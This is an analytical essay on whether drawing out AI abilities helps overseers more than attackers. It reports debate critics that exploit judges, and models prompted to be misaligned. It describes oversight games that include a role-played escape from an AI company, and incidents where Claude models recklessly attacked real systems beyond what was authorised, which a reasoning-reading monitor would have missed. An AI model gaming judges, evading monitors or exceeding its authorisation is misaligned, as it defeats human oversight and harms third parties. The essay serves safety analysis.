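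The critic, Bob, also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, but also made it harder for Bob to explain complicated flaws. The researchers think players will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

They also prompted the model to be misaligned. Training still raised its accuracy, and raised it more with a critic. This shows that rewards can override an instruction, but a prompt is a poor substitute for goals a system holds across situations. Such a system might argue honestly in training because honesty is rewarded there, and behave differently elsewhere. Two copies with the same contrary goals might also not try to expose each other, which would remove the opposition that debate depends on.

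### Overseers against stronger systems

Overseers may also face systems more capable than their own models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models play four games. In each, one model tried to get around oversight and another tried to stop it. The researchers gave every model a separate score for each role, using the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

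1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400)).

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by public votes on chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. The slope shows how much each role benefits from greater general ability.

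They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to work, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together 64% of the time. The table gives their estimates of the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Role that gains more from greater ability | Overseer's chance of success |
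|---|---|---|
| A party game of hidden identities | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Inspecting code for a hidden flaw | Opponent | 10.0% |
| A role-played escape from an AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

In three games, overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did, but their estimated chances of success were poor in two of the three because that advantage doesn't necessarily make up for starting far behind. In debate, the estimate was barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The chances fell further when the gap in ability was larger.

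In the code game, more capable models did better as opponents mainly because the flaws they inserted worked more often. Among flaws that worked, those from more capable models were no more likely to get past the overseer, so general ability didn't seem to make models better at hiding flaws. However, the flaws were often obvious to people.

These numbers are too crude to use as forecasts. The models were told to play a part, they are much less capable than those of late 2026, and public votes measure how much people like an answer as well as how capable a model is. The slopes also apply when a model improves generally, not when training improves only its ability to criticise.

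The formula can still show how carry-over would matter. Suppose an overseer is 400 points behind, and critic training raises its score by 100, which increases its chance of winning from 9% to 15%. If the same training also gives the opponent 40 points through carry-over, the overseer's chance is 12%. The training still helps the overseer, but it would leave the overseer worse off if the opponent gained more than 100 points. Nobody has measured the two gains together.

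### What has been observed

Real incidents can show how models use their abilities when nobody is directing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to it.

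Anthropic found two problems, recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to complete a task) and biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model was therefore able to recognise these signs, but didn't use that ability well while pursuing the task.

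In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures and accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, saying it shouldn't have inferred what a model believed from what the model wrote. It rewrote parts of the record to make the surroundings look more real and ran Mythos 5 again. The model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

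The harmful actions served the exercise the models had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned task. The evidence fits poorly with settled contrary goals, which should appear across tasks and persist when the instructions change. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often in reruns with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Another model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

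The lack of concealment is only weak evidence against contrary goals, because a model told that it is in an authorised exercise has little reason to hide anything. Anthropic also relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Its examination of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than it sounded.

The incidents do bear on premise 2 of the reassuring argument. The prompts asked for a break-in, but the models used their skills against real companies without being told to. An ability can do harm in this way even if the system has no goals of its own. Better reviewers would help only if they didn't adopt the same reasoning as the models. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was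 simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught the incident.

The assessment doesn't cover another incident, which the AI Security Institute reported in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents.

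## Weighing better oversight against misuse

Security teams would also want the hacking skills that models used in those incidents. Whether such an ability is worth eliciting depends on who gains from it and by how much. Overseers can use it to check work. Malicious people can use it to cause harm, a system with goals that conflict with its overseers' goals can use it to avoid detection, and developers can use it to build stronger models sooner.

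The same ability can be worth very different amounts to a system with contrary goals and to people who misuse models. The system gains nothing when overseers elicit a skill it can already use, but it may gain one from training that teaches a new skill. The value to people who misuse models depends on what else they have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this using gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is everything they can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, equipment and access, and an AI model adds some of the rungs.

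In biology, a model that helps people write a protocol may not help them carry it out. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the work. Software attacks have fewer physical obstacles, so a model's score at finding software flaws is a better guide to what an attacker would gain than a biology score is.

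The benefit to developers is less direct. A company with a better reviewer can trust its models with more work, earn more from them, and use the reviewer's scores to train the next model, as DeepSeek did with its proof checker.

### A break-even point

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of those. The share of all outputs that are harmful and get through is

harmful share × (1 − catch rate) = 1% × 0.4 = 0.4%.

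If elicitation raises the catch rate to 80%, this falls to 0.2%. The same training might also lead the model to produce more harmful outputs, but the gain is lost only once their share doubles, because 2% × 0.2 is 0.4% again. In general, overseers break even when the harmful share grows by a factor of

(1 − old catch rate) / (1 − new catch rate).

That leaves a comfortable margin if harmful outputs are no harder to catch than before. But a model that has learned to find flaws may also have learned which flaws reviewers overlook, which could lower the new catch rate. The table shows how quickly the margin shrinks as that rate falls.

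| Catch rate after elicitation | Harmful share at which the gain is lost |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2% |
| 70% | 1.33% |
| 60% | 1%, so any increase is a net loss |
| 50% | 0.8%, so overseers are worse off even without an increase |

An overall catch rate can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose the harmful 1% consists of honest mistakes (0.9% of outputs) and deliberate sabotage (0.1%), and reviewers at first catch 60% of each. After elicitation, they catch 85% of the mistakes but only 35% of the sabotage. The overall catch rate rises to 80%, and the total that gets through halves as before, but the sabotage that gets through rises from 0.04% of outputs to 0.065%. If one act of sabotage does as much damage as 100 mistakes, total damage increases.

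Developers may cancel the gain from better oversight by taking more risk. A company that sees the catch rate rise from 60% to 80% might decide it is safe to give the model twice as much work. The share of harmful outputs that get through would halve, but with twice as many outputs, the number that get through would stay the same. The company would get twice as much useful work, but the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses a mathematical model in which safety work leads an AI lab to take more risk. Depending on the assumptions, the lab's response offsets some, all, or more than all of the safety benefit.

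### Does safety research bring dangerous AI closer?

When Cotra proposed practising on narrowly superhuman models in 2021, one objection was that demonstrating their hidden abilities would attract investment in bigger models. Cotra worried about this less than many colleagues did. Total spending on AI was tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times the spending on the kind of research she proposed, and she expected the total to grow faster. She conceded that an exciting demonstration attracts more money than a written argument.

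A commenter objected that total spending was the wrong comparison, because little of it went to work close to general human-level AI, whereas safety researchers' work might be close to it. Cotra answered that research designed for safety was unlikely to be better at improving capabilities than research designed for that purpose. If it were, companies would be making a mistake by not doing it already. If safety work were 1% of all spending, it would account for only about 5% of progress even if it advanced capabilities five times as much per dollar as the rest.

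ChatGPT made the dispute more heated because OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, a method that safety researchers had helped develop. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, defended the work in early 2023. He argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, and that proposals such as debate rely on the same techniques. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and other early language-model projects at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

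One critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the public had been underestimating language models and would have realized this soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. They disagreed largely about how much a single event can change the course of a technology.

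Conjecture, an AI safety company, answered Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that few researchers were working at the cutting edge, so others might not soon have found an idea that seemed obvious to him. It added that a small gain early in exponential growth can bring catastrophe significantly closer, and that many such gains would add up if every safety researcher reasoned as he did. Money and prestige already reward work on capabilities, and any one group can do it without the others' consent, so Conjecture wanted the case for such work to be overwhelming.

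The point about exponential growth is weaker than it sounds. If AI's abilities double every year, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later milestone forward by about 50 days (log₂ 1.1, or 0.14 years), whether the gain comes now or in ten years. Early gains would matter more only if they sped up growth itself, for example by attracting investment. The point about gains adding up does hold, since ten such gains would bring the milestones forward by about 1.4 years.

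Christiano responded that the argument needed numbers. He first estimated the harm from faster progress at 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work that caused it. He then revised this to about 1%, partly because the first estimate had treated capabilities research as the only thing bringing powerful AI closer. He thought its true share was under 30%, with the rest coming from factors such as cheaper computing and experience with products. He also estimated that ruling out 30% of safety topics because they might advance capabilities would do two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety research by 30%, since researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

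These are guesses by someone with a stake in the answer, as Conjecture's were. They also concern the average safety project, and a project meant to draw more ability out of models could easily have a larger effect on capabilities.

Another argument is that safety research needs time as well as staff. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four lines of thought that each take 25 years to complete. If dangerous AI arrives after 24 years, hiring more people would not have helped finish those four lines in time. Research that advances safety more than capabilities could therefore still do net harm if it shortens the time available. The strength of this argument depends on whether any safety problem is that hard to divide, and on whether AI systems could speed up the slow part.

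### Abilities left unused

Christiano had a further reply, which is that leaving abilities unused stores up trouble. Researchers call the gap between what people get from AI and what they could get an overhang. The argument runs as follows:

1. Current models have abilities that nobody has drawn out.
2. Somebody will draw them out sooner or later.
3. If this happens late, many abilities will appear at once, when models are stronger and more money is available to exploit them.
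4. Safety researchers and the public adapt better to gradual change.
5. So it is better to draw the abilities out early.

He gave an example of how the costs and benefits might balance. Suppose elicitation makes AI look one year more advanced now but brings the most dangerous systems forward by only six months, because building data centres and training staff take time however impressive the models are. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, when progress is slower than it would have been. If f is the fraction of the lost time that comes back and v is the value of a later year relative to a present one, the exchange breaks even when

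f × v = 1.

With f = 0.5, a later year has to be worth twice as much as a present one. Christiano thought later time was considerably more valuable because researchers would be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Even so, he thought acceleration had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3 and was harmful by 2023, though less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the overhang.

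Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was prompting a model to reason step by step, which it said a small circle of enthusiasts knew about for years before the wider field did. One reply was that the practice spread only when models became good enough to benefit, so the delay made little difference. Whether or not the delay mattered, later events support the broader objection. Developers went on to train models to reason at length, which turned a technique for getting better answers from existing models into a way of making stronger ones.

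The conclusion can be false even if premises 2 and 4 are both true, because eliciting abilities early may have other effects. Early elicitation is clearly beneficial only if the abilities would almost certainly have emerged anyway and if eliciting them early attracts no extra investment and inspires no new methods. At the other extreme, if eliciting latent abilities were all it took to make current systems catastrophic, doing it sooner would obviously be a mistake.

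The argument supports measuring unused abilities more strongly than releasing them. A developer that has promised to stop at a certain level of danger needs to know how close its models are to that level, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Evaluators can measure an ability by eliciting it and keep the method private. Some risk remains because the developer will know the method, which may also improve later models.

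It isn't clear how large the overhang is now. In a 2025 discussion, one participant thought it had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out most of the abilities that were easy to reach. They also thought models might still have unused abilities on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Overseers need help with those tasks, so the remaining overhang may be the part that matters most to them.

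### Which abilities to speed up

By 2026 the debate had moved to whether researchers could speed up some abilities but not others. *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, a 2026 blog post, calls reasoning dual-use because it would help both safety researchers and a misaligned AI trying to take control. The post mentions a team led by Caspar Oesterheld at Redwood Research that is working to improve models' conceptual reasoning, which covers philosophy and other questions that no test can settle.

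Opponents of eliciting latent capabilities argue that the same weaknesses in models hold back both safety research and AI development. Models are poor at messy conceptual problems and unreliable when there is no known answer to check against, and a fix for either would help both fields. Opponents expect companies to copy any method that succeeds. They also doubt that lack of skill is the main obstacle to having AI do safety research, since people would first have to trust the AI. Finally, they argue that faster progress leaves less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as getting a law passed.

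Supporters reply that training data can have much narrower effects than a new training method. Someone could make a model fluent in Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan, without making it better at debating ethics. Recordings of philosophers' discussions might similarly improve a model's philosophy but do little for its programming. They also point out that companies already spend vast sums on improving general abilities, so a small safety team would add almost nothing to that effort.

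One supporter acknowledged an awkward consequence of that last reply. The more serious worry is about abilities that would help a system escape control but that companies have no commercial reason to train. The supporter's example was finding flaws in schemes for controlling AI. A small team could advance these abilities considerably because nobody else is working on them.

Overseers want a critic that is skilled at attacking control schemes, so that they can fix their own schemes before a system exploits them. Cotra's and Christiano's main defence, that safety work is a tiny part of overall progress, doesn't apply here, because overseers might be the main source of this skill. The defence applies much better to ordinary code review, which companies would pay for anyway. Overseers who train a critic to attack control schemes therefore have more reason to keep the critic's weights separate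 from those of the models it helps to control.

### Does a higher safety score mean more safety?

If a safety method only makes models more capable in general, people may mistake ordinary progress for progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a test for this:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
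2. They found the weighted combination of those results on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capabilities score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by this score and again by a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

For n models, the agreement is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, the result is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

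Two sets of questions that researchers use in scalable oversight experiments correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, which asks about long texts. Both figures are higher than the average correlation of the general tests with one another, which was 67.5%. But on another safety test, which measures sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, more capable models tended to do worse.

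Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods developed for scalable oversight are repackaged ways of improving capability. Their results don't quite establish that, because they measured how well models answered questions without human involvement. On the timed QuALITY story questions in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, the important result was that people using the model scored 10 points higher than the model by itself. A more capable model would raise both scores, but not necessarily the difference between them.

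A high correlation is still a warning, because general progress can strengthen the systems being overseen as well as the overseers. A better way to evaluate a new method of training critics would be to count how many more flaws the critic catches, then subtract any improvement in the same model's success at getting flaws past a fixed reviewer. The 2024 figures come from older models, but researchers could apply the test to current ones.

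### Who learns of a flaw first

Software and cryptography offer the best evidence so far on how these gains divide in practice, because models already find real flaws there. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that NIST, the US standards agency, was considering as a defence against future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model found an unnoticed symmetry in its mathematics in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

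The discovery of the HAWK attack was about as favourable to defenders as such a discovery can be. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July, thanking them for helping to verify it (The Hacker News, 2026). *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers then withdrew HAWK from NIST's process. No system was using HAWK yet, so nobody had to repair anything.

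A second result in the same work is closer to pure elicitation. Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best known attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. At first the model didn't attempt the problem, treating it as impossible. A researcher then told it that models tend not to try and need a lot of prompting. Over the next few days, the researcher sent a few more short messages that rejected easy targets and asked for new ideas but contained no cryptography. The model then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A malicious customer could have written the same messages, though the run cost about as much as the one on HAWK.

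The model found that attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains that the HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. Attackers mostly want attacks of that kind and can discard the rest. Defenders also want to know about subtle weaknesses, so they have more checking to do.

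The PHP flaws were more dangerous because an estimated 70% of websites already run on PHP, a programming language. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it and reported them, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word had leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers with AI would outpace the fixes. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, though nobody had reported mass exploitation. A fix protects a website only after its owner installs it, and owners were still installing the fixes when the attacks began.

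The most recent repair is also the slowest. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which issued a public warning on 2 December. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard from its American partner through classified channels. The companies named no algorithms and said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

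*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long a few organisations knew about the flaws before everyone else did.

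| Flaw | Who knew first | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Anthropic, then the designers in June and the public on 28 July | Withdrawal, with no systems to change |
| PHP | The researchers who found it, then PHP's developers, with an early leak | Fixes on 21 October, which each website then had to install |
| Cryptography in current use | Anthropic and OpenAI, then the US government, its British partner and the public | A switch to newer standards, which the two companies aim to finish in the first half of 2027 |

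A simple model shows why repair time matters so much. Suppose attackers are equally likely to find a flaw at any moment and take T months on average. The chance that they find it before a repair that takes t months is

1 − e^(−t/T).

If T is 12 months, a one-month repair leaves an 8% chance and a seven-month repair a 44% chance. If elicitation also helps attackers and halves T to six months, these rise to 15% and 69%. Defenders who repair quickly can tolerate attackers having better tools, provided their own tools find the flaws first. The same change harms defenders who repair slowly much more. According to the joint statement, American labs aren't the only ones doing such research.

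Withholding the method lengthens T, but other researchers can learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to find. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching to a different encryption method also won't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that AI companies and other firms signed an open letter in August 2026 urging organisations to use what they called the "defenders' window". The signatories predicted that AI would carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. The window exists only while defenders have better models or earlier warning than attackers, and it helps only those who can fix the flaws the models find. CSIS describes systems in a government-sponsored contest that found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software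 but produced only 11 patches.

### Limiting the users or limiting the model

Developers can try to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one model sold in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. This lets vetted defenders use abilities that anonymous customers can't easily reach, which is the advantage that a defenders' window requires.

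But Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the arrangement doesn't change the model's abilities. If the model had goals contrary to its developer's, safeguards that block harmful actions regardless of who initiates them might still stop it, as long as it was running behind them. Vetting customers would not stop it, and neither would safeguards that a developer switches off for internal work. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and restricting access does not limit those capabilities.

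Removing dangerous material from training does change the model. The Chinese company Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. It failed twice as many tasks as before but kept about 83% of the improvement over its predecessor. This may be because much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning, which no developer would want to remove.

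| | Restricting access | Removing training material |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse the model | Harder for them to reach the ability | A weaker tool for everyone |
| A system with contrary goals | Same abilities as before | Somewhat weaker abilities |
| Overseers and defenders | Full ability if the developer approves them | They lose some of the ability too |
| Developers building stronger models | Full use of the model | Some loss of useful skill |

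Restricting access affects only a system's users, and removing material limits what the system could achieve if its goals were bad, but neither remedy changes its goals. Removing material about attacks may also weaken oversight by making a model worse at recognising an attack in another model's code.

Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, so it can't control who uses the model, and any remaining protection must come from the model itself. The strength of that protection depends on whether the filtering removed the missing skill or only made it harder to bring out. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the public model on a few worked attacks in a sealed environment and measuring how quickly its score returned to 90.5%. If a handful of examples were enough, anyone able to fine-tune the model could recover the skill just as easily.
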